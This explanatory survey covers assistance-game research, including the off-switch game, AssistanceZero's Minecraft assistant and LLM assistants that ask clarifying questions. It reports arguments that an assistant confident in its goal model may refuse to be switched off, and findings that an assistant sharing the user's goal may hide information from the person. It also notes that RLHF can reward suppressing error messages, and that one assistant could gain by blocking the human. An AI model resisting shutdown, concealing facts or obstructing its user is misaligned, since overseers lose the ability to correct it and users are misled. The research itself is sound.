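Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define an assistance game by a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A^H$ for the human and another set $A^R$ for the assistant, a set $\Theta$ of possible goals, and a discount factor $\gamma$. At the start, a known probability distribution determines the first state $s_1$ and the goal $\theta$, but only the human sees $\theta$. At each step both players act, the environment moves to a new state, and both receive the same reward $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$. The human's policy $\pi_H$ depends on the state and the goal. The assistant's policy $\pi_R$ depends only on the history of states and actions so far. Together they try to maximise

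$$J(\pi_H,\pi_R)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\right]$$

In the cleaning-robot example, $\theta$ could be the penalty for breaking the vase. The person knows whether it is 0 or 300, but the robot sees only which way the person walks. Ordinary reward learning would first estimate the penalty and then optimise the robot's behaviour for that estimate. In an assistance game the robot learns and acts at the same time, so learning more about the penalty is worthwhile only if it could change what the robot does later.

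Alan Fern and colleagues described much the same game in 2014 under the name "hidden-goal MDP". In 2020, Rohin Shah and others at Berkeley showed that once the human's policy is fixed, finding the assistant's best response is a single-agent problem with a hidden variable, known as a partially observable MDP or POMDP. This simplifies the problem, but POMDPs are still intractable in general. Before 2025, researchers had solved assistance games only in small two-dimensional grids with about ten possible goals or fewer, such as collecting lemons or gemstones.

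### Why an uncertain assistant defers

The best-known result about these games concerns a robot with an off switch. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell published it in 2017 as *The Off-Switch Game*. The robot is considering an action worth $U$ to the person, but doesn't know $U$. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off. A person who knows $U$ and decides correctly allows the action only when $U$ is positive, so waiting is worth the average of $\max(U,0)$. Waiting is never worse than the other two options:

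$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]\ \ge\ \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

Suppose the cleaning robot is about to shred some papers. It thinks there is a 60% chance that they are rubbish, which makes shredding worth 10 points, and a 40% chance that the person needs them, which makes it worth −10. Shredding at once earns 2 points on average, switching off earns 0, and waiting for the person to decide earns 6. The robot has no reason to disable its off switch, because the person's decision gives it information it lacks. If it were certain that the papers were rubbish, shredding at once and waiting would both earn 10, so it would gain nothing by waiting.

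Whether the robot should defer also depends on how reliable the person's judgement is. Let $p$ be the probability that the papers are rubbish, and let the person make the wrong decision with probability $q$. Waiting then earns $10(p-q)$ and acting earns $10(2p-1)$. When $p$ is above one half, the robot does better to wait only if $q<1-p$, meaning that the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot. A robot that is 60% sure the papers are rubbish should therefore wait if the person errs less than 40% of the time, while one that is 99% sure should wait only if the person errs less than 1% of the time. The game also leaves out the disruption of interrupting someone, which would make the robot wait less often.

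A robot that overrules a person does no harm if its confidence is justified, but it is dangerous if it has learned from a wrong model of the person or never considered the true goal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, made this objection to Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley under the name "fully updated deference", arguing that once an assistant has learned all it can from people, it has no further reason to defer to them. Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Machine Alignment Monday 10/3/22* (2022) illustrates the problem with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about people's preferences, as the theory recommends, but only about the colour.

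Shah, a former student of Russell's, answered the objection in online discussions in 2022. He saw nothing wrong with an assistant refusing to be switched off if it really has the right set of possible goals and the right model of people. He compared it to parents who want the best for a toddler and don't obey when the toddler, in a rage, wishes them dead. Such an assistant would also keep learning for a long time. If it had a billion years ahead of it, a thousand years would be a millionth of its time, so it would be worth spending them to learn a single fact that had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of the result. He agreed, however, that an assistant nobody can switch off leaves designers less room for error.

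### When an assistant has reason to hide things

In the off-switch game the person knows what the action is worth, but in practice people see only part of what an assistant does. This is why RLHF can reward an assistant for suppressing an error message. Assistance games only partly solve this problem. Berkeley researchers often present them as a solution because the assistant's reward is the person's actual goal, so it gains nothing by fooling the person. But *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024), by Scott Emmons, Caspar Oesterheld, Vincent Conitzer and Russell, showed that even an assistant that shares the person's goal exactly may do best by interfering with what the person can see.

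One reason is that hiding a fact from a person can reveal what they prefer. For example, a person chooses between two programs, one of which is 2 points better today because it is faster. The programs also have different layouts, and getting the layout they prefer is worth 1 point to the person. The assistant will later prepare ten documents, each worth 1 point if it uses the preferred layout.

If the person sees the speeds, they choose the faster program whichever layout they like, so the assistant learns nothing about their layout preference and gets about five of the ten documents right. If the assistant hides the speeds, the person chooses by layout and the assistant gets all ten right. Hiding the speeds loses half a point on average and gains five. Emmons and colleagues found that the assistant no longer has a reason to hide them if the person can tell it what they prefer, or if the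 person plays the game optimally, which would mean choosing the slower program on purpose to signal their preference.

An assistant may also have reason to hide information from people because they make mistakes. Suppose option A is better than option B by 1 point on half of all days and by 7 on the other half, and the person is Boltzmann-rational with $\lambda=1$. If they see each day's gap, they choose A 73% of the time when it is 1 and nearly always when it is 7, and gain 3.86 points over B on average. If they know only that the average gap is 4, they choose A 98% of the time and gain 3.93, so an assistant that shares their goal would hide the daily gap.

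Emmons and colleagues also proved that an optimal assistant must sometimes interfere even when the person plays optimally. These existence results don't show how often real tasks would give an assistant a reason to interfere. But they mean that a shared goal doesn't guarantee openness, so a designer who wants an assistant never to hide anything has to require that separately.

### A game with 10^400 goals

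Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger assistance game than anyone had solved before. In the Minecraft Building Assistance Game, a person builds a house in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells while an assistant tries to help. Each cell holds one of ten block types, including air. A player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. This gives more than 20,000 possible actions, although most are invalid at any given moment. The person can see a transparent blueprint of the target house, but the assistant cannot.

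The targets are houses that people designed for an earlier Minecraft dataset, scaled down where necessary, with some kept back for testing. Both players gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal and lose 1 point for each incorrect one. Counting every possible arrangement gives more than $10^{400}$ goals, but the problem is easier than that number suggests because real houses have foundations, walls and roofs. An assistant can therefore dig out a foundation while knowing very little about the rest of the house. Later stages such as decoration need much more specific information.

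Laidlaw and colleagues first trained an assistant with PPO, the algorithm used for InstructGPT, alongside a fixed computer model of the human builder. The assistant easily learned to build houses when it was shown the target, but contributed 0% of the house when it wasn't. An assistant that is only 30% sure which block belongs in a cell loses 0.4 points on average by placing its best guess. Nearly all its guesses are poor early in training, so it learns to build nothing. The shared reward also depends on the human's actions, which adds noise.

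Removing the network's memory, rewarding the assistant only for blocks it placed itself, and adding a bonus for correct placements raised the assistant's contribution to 7.2%. Rewarding only the assistant's own blocks helps training but abandons the assistance game. Laidlaw and colleagues warned that such an assistant could gain by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

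Their solution, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from choosing what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and searching ahead. AlphaZero needs to know the result and the reward of each move, and an assistant knows neither, because both depend on the person's hidden goal. AssistanceZero therefore trains one network with four outputs, called heads:

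- The policy head proposes actions for the assistant.
- The value head estimates the total future reward.
- The goal head gives, for every cell, a probability for each type of block in the finished house.
- The human-action head predicts what the person will do next.

To choose an action, the program simulates many possible futures. At each point in a simulation, with history $h$, it picks the assistant's action $a$ that maximises

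$$Q(h,a)+c\,\pi(a|h)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(h,b)}}{1+N(h,a)}$$

$Q$ is the action's average value in the simulations so far, $N$ is the number of times the program has tried it, $\pi$ is the probability the policy head gives it, and $c$ sets the weight on exploration. An action gets a large bonus if the policy head gives it a high probability but the program has rarely tried it.

The program then samples the person's response from the human-action head and works out the new state. The goal head supplies the expected reward. If it gives a 70% chance that a cell should be wood, placing wood there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points. When a simulation reaches a situation that the program hasn't seen before, the value head estimates the remaining reward, and the program updates the average values of the actions along the path. After the simulations, it usually takes the action it tried most often.

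The network learns from the games that result. Its policy head learns to match the choices that the search made, its value head to predict the reward actually earned, its goal head to predict the true house, and its fourth head to predict the person's actual moves. The goal head tended to overfit to the most recent houses, so a fifth term in the loss discourages it from changing its earlier predictions too much. In a small test, dropping this term cut the assistant's share of the house from 25.2% to 18.1%, although the margins of error were about five points each. Removing the network's memory cut the share to nothing, since an assistant with no record of the person's moves has little to infer the goal from.

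With the same human model used to train PPO, AssistanceZero built 27.0% of the house. The human model made 158 placements and removals, down from 200 when it worked alone, and the two together completed 79.8% of the house, up from 70.8%.

### Which model of the person

An assistant that trains with a simulated person learns to help that simulation, so a misspecified human model is as much a problem here as in IRL. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. Two learned to build by maximising reward, including one based on Boltzmann rationality. Three imitated recordings of five people building houses, 18 episodes in all, half of them with an experienced player helping. The last three used piKL, a tree search that starts from an imitation model's probabilities, so that the simulated person keeps human habits but also makes progress. The table gives both reward-based models and the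 best imitation and piKL models.

| Model of the person | Error in predicting real people's actions (cross-entropy) | House built after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (Boltzmann-rational) | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The reward-based models build far too fast and predict people badly. The imitation model predicts people best but builds slowly because small errors accumulate, as in behaviour cloning. The piKL model comes close on both measures. Its speed is close partly because Laidlaw and colleagues considered the speed of real builders when they chose how to balance reward against imitation.

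They then trained an assistant with each model and tested each assistant with all eight models. Assistants trained with the two reward-based models did worst, and those trained with piKL did best overall. Boltzmann rationality, the standard assumption in much reward learning research, was therefore a poor basis for an assistant even in a simple building game.

### Tests against other assistants and with real people

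For the main comparison, Laidlaw and colleagues imitated the way companies train language models. They used a human model to generate 10,000 episodes of house-building, removed the blueprint from the data, and trained a network to predict the builder's next action. Like a code-completion tool, this pretrained assistant acts only when it can predict the person's next action with confidence. They then fine-tuned it on recordings of the experienced player helping, after trying 540 combinations of settings. They tested all the assistants with the piKL human model in 1,000 episodes.

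| Assistant | House completed | Placements and removals by the human model | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Pretrained and fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Assistance game | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The fine-tuned assistant had only nine recorded episodes of expert help to learn from. The assistance-game assistant's human model also depended on scarce recordings, but the assistant could then practise in simulation for as long as training lasted. The result shows that an assistant with a good human model can learn a lot from a small amount of data. It is weaker evidence about how well supervised fine-tuning would work with the much larger sets of demonstrations that AI companies collect.

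Sixteen people then built a house with each kind of assistant. Each participant built the same house five times, once for practice and then alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with the AssistanceZero assistant and with an expert human helper, in varying order. Nobody told them which helper was which. They rated helpfulness on a five-point scale:

- The fine-tuned assistant scored 1.7 (±0.3, a 90% confidence interval).
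- The AssistanceZero assistant scored 3.1 (±0.4).
- The expert human scored 4.0 (±0.5).

Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than when they built alone. They were impressed by how it responded to corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. It did this without being programmed to, because it treats the person's actions as evidence about the goal.

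The paper presents assistance games as an alternative to RLHF but includes no full RLHF baseline. Laidlaw and colleagues gave several reasons. RLHF usually assumes a single agent, and the Minecraft game has two. For language models, raters compare two versions of the last message in a conversation. The equivalent in Minecraft would be to compare single actions, but more than half of these are movements, and it is hard to say whether a step left helps more than a step up. Laidlaw and colleagues also cited evidence that supervised fine-tuning alone can come close to RLHF in language models.

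These reasons explain the omission, but the claim that assistance games are better than RLHF remains untested. The researchers could have asked people to compare whole stretches of play, as Christiano and colleagues did with their clips, although the second player would still complicate this. The experiment also did not test whether assistance games discourage deception, the other advantage that Laidlaw and colleagues claim over RLHF, because both players see the grid and each other's actions and there is little the assistant could hide.

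### New theory in 2026

AssistanceZero treats the human as a fixed part of the environment and finds the assistant's best response. In the 2016 game, the person was also supposed to act in ways that teach the assistant. Two theory papers from 2026 return to this harder version.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026), from Princeton, starts with a failure of ordinary IRL. A person and a robot take turns placing blocks, and two blocks already form a stack. The target is either wide, which needs two more blocks at the side, or tall, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1. The robot assigns probability $b$ to the wide target.

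Suppose the person wants the wide target and places a block at the side. An IRL robot assumes that the person is simply building. Anyone who wants the wide target must place a block at the side, while someone who wants the tall one would do so half the time. By Bayes' rule, the robot's new probability for the wide target is

$$\frac{b}{b+\tfrac12(1-b)}=\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

If $b$ is 0.3, this is only 0.46, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes the tall target. Placing a block on top would not help either, because it would make the robot certain that the person wants the tall target. Whenever $b$ is below one third, the person cannot get the wide target built, however rational the robot assumes they are. Lazarski and Fisac call such a robot incorrigible, meaning that nothing the person does can correct it in time.

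Their solution has the robot reason through a short chain:

1. Imagine a person who ignores the robot and just builds.
2. Imagine a literal robot that interprets every action as coming from that person.
3. Imagine a person who foresees the literal robot's response and chooses the action with the best joint result.
4. Interpret the real person's action as the choice of the person in step 3.

In step 3, someone who wants the tall target places a block on top, because this makes the literal robot certain of the goal. A block at the side therefore signals that the person wants the wide target. In the limit of a perfectly rational person, the robot becomes certain of the goal after one action, whatever it believed before.

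Lazarski and Fisac proved that this solves the whole game optimally if every goal has its own signal and sending the signal carries no penalty for the person. The computation grows linearly with the number of goals, so it is very fast for two targets but infeasible for a list of $10^{400}$ houses.

The guarantee is also fragile. Under their formulas, with $b$ at 0.01, a person who wants the tall target prefers one signal over the other in step 3 by less than 0.02 points. To overcome the robot's initial belief, they would have to choose correctly 99% of the time on a difference that small. A real person might also be just building, in which case someone who wants the tall target but happens to place a block at the side would lead the robot to build the wide one.

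Lazarski and Fisac mention earlier criticism that such robots depend too much on assumptions about people. They reply that these robots respond more strongly to people's actions, and so give them more control, even if the model of people is inaccurate. They tested the method only in the block example, not with human participants.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), by a Berkeley group that includes Russell, studies how a person and an assistant could learn to cooperate over many rounds. In each round the person has a preference that the assistant cannot see. The person acts, the assistant responds, and both see the reward. The group measures success by assistance regret, the difference between what the pair earns and what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned in hindsight.

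Finding that pair is hard because the number of combinations grows very quickly. With ten possible preferences, five actions for the person and five for the assistant, there are $5^{10}\times5^{5}$, or about 30 billion. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues found that the problem has diminishing returns, which lets an algorithm reach at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible reward without checking every combination. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than this fraction unless two classes of computational problems, RP and NP, are equal, which most experts believe is false.

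In their method, the person's algorithm computes a plan for both players and follows the person's half. The plan changes rarely, which gives the assistant time to learn a good response from the rewards alone. The total shortfall below the 63% level grows no faster than about $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ rounds, so halving the average shortfall takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the two players agree in advance which sequences of human actions stand for which assistant policies, the rate improves to $\sqrt T$ and halving takes four times as many.

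These are the first learning algorithms for assistance games that are both efficient and provably near-optimal, but they rely on the strong assumption that the person runs an algorithm too. They also assume that the assistant sees the true reward after every round, which most real assistants do not. Their running time grows with the number of possible preferences, so, like the Princeton method, they cannot handle a problem as large as the Minecraft game. AssistanceZero can handle that game, but it has no theoretical guarantee.

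### Shah's objections and the Minecraft evidence

In the 2022 discussions, Shah said that assistance games described well what people want from an assistant. He chose not to work on them mainly because he expected them to fit badly with the way AI was developing, rather than because of off switches. Assistance games need an explicit probability distribution over a huge space of possible rewards. No good techniques for this existed, and he expected artificial general intelligence to arrive before they did.

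He also pointed out that deep learning searches for a network that behaves well on its training data, and that many different networks do. Some of them might reason like an ideal assistant, which is uncertain about the goal and tries to learn it, but training on behaviour alone doesn't determine whether developers get one of those. He said he would have been much more enthusiastic if progress had been coming from explicit planning or search.

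AssistanceZero partly addresses the first objection. Its goal head represents an explicit distribution over more than $10^{400}$ houses with 1,100 × 10 = 11,000 probabilities. This works because the reward is a sum over cells, so the program can value a block using only the probabilities for that cell and ignore how the cells depend on one another. A goal such as "write a fair reference for this employee" does not break down into parts this way, and nobody has shown how to represent a distribution over such goals as compactly.

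The evidence on the second objection is mixed. AssistanceZero relies on search, the kind of method Shah considered a better match, so its success doesn't show that assistance games suit ordinary deep learning. PPO, which had no search, failed almost completely. But after training, the policy head did as well with the search switched off as the full system, building 27.3% of the house, so an ordinary network had learned to behave like a helpful assistant. The experiment didn't test whether the network would remain uncertain and responsive in situations far from its training data, and Shah doubted that looking at behaviour could settle that question.

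Shah's third worry was that the safety margins were narrow. If the assistant's model of how people's behaviour relates to their goals is slightly wrong, it may infer a slightly wrong reward, and a powerful system pursuing that reward could still cause a catastrophe. He was unsure how serious this was, because evidence that people don't want to be murdered is everywhere, and the assistant's model would have to be badly wrong for it to infer otherwise. If this had been the only problem, he would still have wanted a large part of the field to work on assistance games.

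A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Is CIRL a promising agenda*, who liked the approach, said more bluntly that it faces the same difficulty: nobody has a satisfactory model of how people's preferences relate to what an assistant can observe, and inference becomes impractical as environments grow.

The Minecraft results are encouraging on this point, but only for everyday errors. An assistant using a model built from 18 episodes with five people was able to help 16 others, and worse models made assistants less helpful but not disastrous. This agrees with the earlier experiments by Chan and colleagues. But a wrong block lowers the score by only one point and the person can break it again, so an error in the human model could not have caused the kind of irreversible harm Shah had in mind.

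## Assistance games applied to conversation

Assistance games suit conversation well because people rarely tell an AI system everything that matters to them when they make a request. Laidlaw and colleagues ended their Minecraft paper by sketching an assistance game for language models, which keeps the same formal definition and changes only what each part contains.

| Part of the game | In Minecraft | In conversation |
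|---|---|---|
| Actions | Moving, placing and breaking blocks | Messages |
| State | The grid | All messages so far |
| Hidden goal | The blueprint of the house | A written description of a task |
| Model of the person | Imitation of recorded players plus planning | A language model prompted to act as someone with that task, perhaps fine-tuned on real chats |
| Reward | Correct blocks minus incorrect ones | A second language model's verdict on whether the task is done |

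For a coding assistant, the goal could instead be a set of tests that the program must pass, some of them hidden from the user. Laidlaw and colleagues expected assistance games to have two advantages over RLHF. First, an assistant that has to finish an unknown task by the end of the conversation has a reason to ask questions. Second, it gains nothing by fooling the simulated user, because the judge is given the task. The second advantage depends on the judge, since a judge that reads only the chat can miss a suppressed error message, as a human rater can.

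Laidlaw and colleagues did not build this system. Other groups have since built large parts of it, though without AssistanceZero's tree search.

### When to ask a question

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, most of them at the National University of Singapore, defined a conversational assistance game whose state also includes the outside world, such as a room or a code base. The shared reward is a final score that depends on the user's hidden intent $\theta$, minus the burden on the user of reading questions, writing answers and dealing with wrong actions. The conversation ends when the assistant acts in one variant, while in the other the user can correct the assistant and let it try again.

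Existing solvers for assistance games cannot handle intents written in ordinary language, so the group's method, REVOIR, looks only one step ahead. It requires no training and works by prompting a language model at every turn:

1. The model proposes several possible intents, five in the question-answering tests, and scores how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR rescales the scores into probabilities.
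2. The model drafts an answer and several possible questions.
3. For each question, the model plays a user with each intent in turn and replies. REVOIR updates the probabilities after each reply and estimates how good the assistant's next answer would be.
4. REVOIR asks the best question if its value, after costs, is higher than the value of acting now.

The value of asking is

$$V^{\text{ask}}=\mathbb{E}\big[V^{\text{act}}(b')\big]-C(\text{question})-C(\text{reply})$$

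where $b'$ is the set of probabilities after the user's reply, $V^{\text{act}}$ is the value of acting on them, and $C$ is the cost of a message.

Suppose someone asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. The assistant estimates a 60% chance that they mean the 1947 film and a 40% chance that they mean the 1994 remake. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and asking which film they mean subtracts 0.1. Answering at once scores 0.6 on average, and asking first scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the assistant should ask.

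The result changes if the user can correct a wrong answer, also with a penalty of 0.1. Answering at once then yields 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.96, which is better than asking. Asking is better again once the penalty for correcting a mistake exceeds 0.25, as it might if the assistant were about to delete files. Methods that ask until they reach a set level of confidence don't account for this penalty, and may also ask about details that would not change the answer.

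The list of intents partly answers Shah's objection that nobody could represent uncertainty over a huge space of goals. It replaces a full distribution with five weighted sentences, but it covers only the intents the language model generates. If the true intent is missing, REVOIR can recover only if the model generates it on a later turn.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions. GPT-4o-mini played the user and graded the answers from 0 to 1. The table shows results with Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant. ReAct is a standard prompting method in which the model reasons before each step. The information-gain method is a version of REVOIR that aims only to reduce uncertainty.

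| Method | Questions | Score | Questions and corrections, if the user can correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| ReAct | 3.80 | 0.541 | 5.09 | 0.568 |
| Information gain, smallest word budget | 1.96 | 0.526 | 3.63 | 0.560 |
| REVOIR, smallest word budget | 1.94 | 0.537 | 2.24 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, best-scoring budget | 5.57 | 0.553 | 3.63 | 0.569 |
| Shown the reference answer | 0 | 0.619 | 0 | 0.619 |

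REVOIR reduces the user's effort more than it improves the answers. When users could correct it, it reached nearly the same score as ReAct in fewer than half as many exchanges. In the variant without corrections, it used about four times as many tokens as ReAct even at its smallest budget.

With GPT-5.4-mini, more reasoning effort made the ReAct assistant ask fewer questions but did not consistently raise its score. Given enough reasoning effort, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite beat every interactive method by answering directly without asking questions, because its answers listed the actors from several versions of the film. The grader did not penalise length, so the high score does not show that users would prefer such answers.

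The gains were larger on ADAPT, a simulated household where the assistant cooks for someone with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. With example users in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of preferences for those users and 56.0% for new ones. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Part of this gap may be due to REVOIR's planning, which applied the benchmark's own scoring formula to the preferences it inferred. REVOIR also did better when it tracked each preference separately, much as the Minecraft assistant predicted each cell separately.

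### Training an assistant to ask

REVOIR leaves the language model's weights unchanged. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained the assistant instead. In this work, mostly from Google, one copy of Gemma 2 9B plays a user who knows which meaning of an ambiguous question is intended, and another copy plays the assistant. The assistant can answer directly, answer several interpretations at once, or first ask a single question. Its reward is

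$$R=\text{accuracy}-\alpha\,n-\beta\,w$$

where accuracy is the word overlap with the reference answer on a scale of 0 to 100, $n$ is the number of questions and $w$ is the number of words in the final answer. The assistant sees both prices, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, in its prompt. If a question would raise expected accuracy by 10 points, it is worth asking at $\alpha=2$ but not at $\alpha=20$.

For each query and pair of prices, the team sampled many conversations and found the sequence of moves with the highest average reward across all interpretations. They then fine-tuned the assistant on the best conversations that followed that sequence, and repeated the process three times. They averaged across interpretations because a lucky guess would otherwise look like a good strategy.

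On AmbigQA, another set of ambiguous questions, the trained assistant asked a clarifying question in 55% of conversations when there was no penalty for asking, 43% at a penalty of 2 and 18% at a penalty of 20. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the same penalties in its prompt, asked more often as the penalty rose, from 24% to 50%. On ambiguous questions about financial documents, training raised accuracy from 55.3 to 65.7, and the trained assistant earned a reward of 54.3, compared with 45.5 for always asking.

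This method is close to the one in the Minecraft paper, with reference answers instead of the judge. But the assistant keeps no explicit probability distribution over the user's possible intents, so its uncertainty shows only in its behaviour. All the users were simulated, and Berant and colleagues checked by hand that the simulations followed the instructions they were given.

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), Pranav, Cherep and colleagues at MIT, BITS Pilani and Dartmouth created hidden goals by removing details from long captions of photographs. A language model split each caption into details, each with a yes-or-no check such as "Is the car red?". The researchers hid between one and 15 details and had a model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request for an image.

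The assistant, Qwen3-8B, could ask as many questions as there were hidden details. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite played the user, with instructions to answer only what the assistant asked. The assistant then wrote a full description, and a judge scored it by the fraction of hidden details it contained. For each request, the training algorithm compared 32 conversations and reinforced those that scored above their average, so details that the assistant could guess without asking had little effect on training.

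The trained assistant recovered 78.2% of the hidden details, up from 27.7% before training. When neither version could ask questions, the figures were 13.6% and 14.8%, so the improvement came from the questions. When the assistant decided for itself when to stop, it usually asked too few questions, and recovery fell by 7 to 13 points on average, depending on the training and the simulated user.

The team then ran a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 rounds. Participants looked at a photograph, wrote a request to reproduce it, and answered up to 15 questions from the assistant, stopping whenever they wanted. Each person used both the trained and the untrained assistant.

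| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words exchanged | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time in seconds | 533.7 | 439.9 |
| Gain in similarity, description to reference caption | 0.0177 | 0.0350 |
| Gain in similarity, generated image to photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The trained assistant asked fewer questions, but they were about 21 words longer each, probably because training limited the number of questions and not their length. The similarity scores come from an embedding model, which turns text and images into vectors, so they do not measure whether people were more satisfied. Participants could also look at a fixed target throughout the task. Someone who is still deciding what they want may find long questions harder to answer.

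### Assistance without inferring a goal

A Berkeley and Princeton group that includes Anca Dragan dropped goal inference altogether. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained a coding assistant to increase the user's empowerment, meaning how much the user's own actions influence what happens next. They measure it as the mutual information $I$ between the next token the person writes, $\ell_{n+1}$, and the text that eventually follows, $\ell^{+}$, given the text so far:

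$$I(\ell_{n+1};\ell^{+}\,|\,\ell_{1:n})\ \le\ H(\ell_{n+1}\,|\,\ell_{1:n})$$

The entropy $H$ on the right measures how unpredictable the next token is. Writing predictable tokens gives a person little influence, so an assistant can write them without taking away any real choice. The method goes through existing programs and picks the longest continuation whose total probability under a language model stays above a threshold. It then fine-tunes the assistant to suggest that continuation and stop.

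If the next four tokens have probabilities of 95%, 90%, 98% and 40%, their running product is 0.95, 0.86, 0.84 and 0.34. With the threshold of about 0.80 from the simulated tests, the assistant learns to suggest three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer. The inequality works in only one direction, so an unpredictable token need not be important. For example, a variable's name is hard to guess but rarely affects what the program does.

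In the user study, 18 people solved programming problems with this assistant and with a Llama-3.1-8B without further training, whose suggestions could not exceed 20 tokens. Fourteen of them (78%) said they would prefer the empowerment assistant in practice (p = 0.015, or about 0.03 in a two-sided test). 61% found its suggestions more relevant, which is not statistically significant. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, against 6.2% for the baseline, and each saw about 208 suggestions instead of 333. The study therefore shows that people liked an assistant that interrupted less. The empowerment assistant also beat baselines fine-tuned on fixed-length completions, but only in tests with a simulated programmer.

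Ellis and colleagues describe empowerment as a special case of the assistance game in which empowerment stands in for the person's reward. The assistant still leaves open decisions to the person, which was one purpose of the game, but it no longer learns the person's goal. The Minecraft assistant could work out from one or two corrections what else to undo. An empowerment assistant reads the edited program and predicts what usually comes next, so it helps least when the person wants something unusual. Greater influence is also a proxy for what the person wants, and someone who wants to finish a job may not want more options.

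*GTAlign* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drops the shared reward. It trains a model to write a table of payoffs for the user and for itself before it answers, and then to choose the response with the highest joint welfare, $\sqrt{UL}$, where $U$ is the user's welfare and $L$ the model's. User ratings rose by 11.3%. But payoffs of 0.9 for the user and 0.4 for the model count the same as 0.6 for each, so the model can trade the user's interests against its own, a conflict that a shared reward rules out. An operator can also edit the table to suit its pricing. In one example, a change from subscription to pay-per-use pricing turned a clarifying question into a direct answer.

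### When the user model is a language model

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues proved that, before costs, asking never lowers the expected reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{reply}}\Big[\max_a\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim b'}[G(a,\theta)]\Big]\ \ge\ \max_a\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim b}[G(a,\theta)]$$

Here $G$ is the reward for action $a$ under intent $\theta$, and $b$ and $b'$ are the probabilities before and after the reply. The off-switch result has the same form, with the person's decision in place of the reply. The proof requires a fixed list of actions, exact Bayesian updating, and replies that follow the distribution the assistant expects.

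A second result relaxes the first requirement, because a language model writes new candidate answers after each reply. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and each candidate has at least a 50% chance of coming within 0.05 of the best possible reward. The best of five candidates then falls short of that reward by at most 0.08 on average, while the bound for a single candidate is 0.525. In the film example, a reply improves the best expected reward by 0.4, so five candidates are enough for the guarantee and one is not. REVOIR used one candidate answer in the question-answering tests, so evidence of any advantage there has to come from the experiments.

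The condition on replies is harder to meet. Suppose that 40% of real users answer the question about the film wrongly because they confuse the two versions. Asking then earns 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, less than answering at once, although the assistant still calculates 0.9. If that 40% instead say that they don't know, asking earns 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.74 and is still worthwhile. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that REVOIR performed well with a user who sometimes gave replies such as "I don't remember exactly", but those replies were all non-answers, which do less harm than wrong answers.

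Evidence suggests that language models imitate users poorly. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same set of tasks. The simulated users gave more positive feedback than real ones, and more capable models were not reliably better imitators. According to *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), models trained as assistants are too cooperative and well organised when they play users. It instead trains a model specifically to write like a user, which is in effect the optional fine-tuning step in Laidlaw and colleagues' recipe. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) argues that a simulator should also judge each reply as a real user would, which earlier training left out.

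For REVOIR, nine annotators read logged conversations and judged whether the final answer would have satisfied them. Their verdict matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 cases. But they agreed with only eight of its 18 rejections, so the simulated user was often stricter than people. An assistant tuned to this simulated user would overestimate how often people would correct it.

An exact solution is therefore guaranteed to be the best assistant only for the simulated user, and REVOIR only approximates one. The theory does not limit how much worse the assistant could do with real people. The protection against deception holds up better in the two trained systems, because the reward depends on the hidden reference and not on the simulated user's approval. That protection is still only as good as the scoring, as shown by the Gemini answers that listed every actor.

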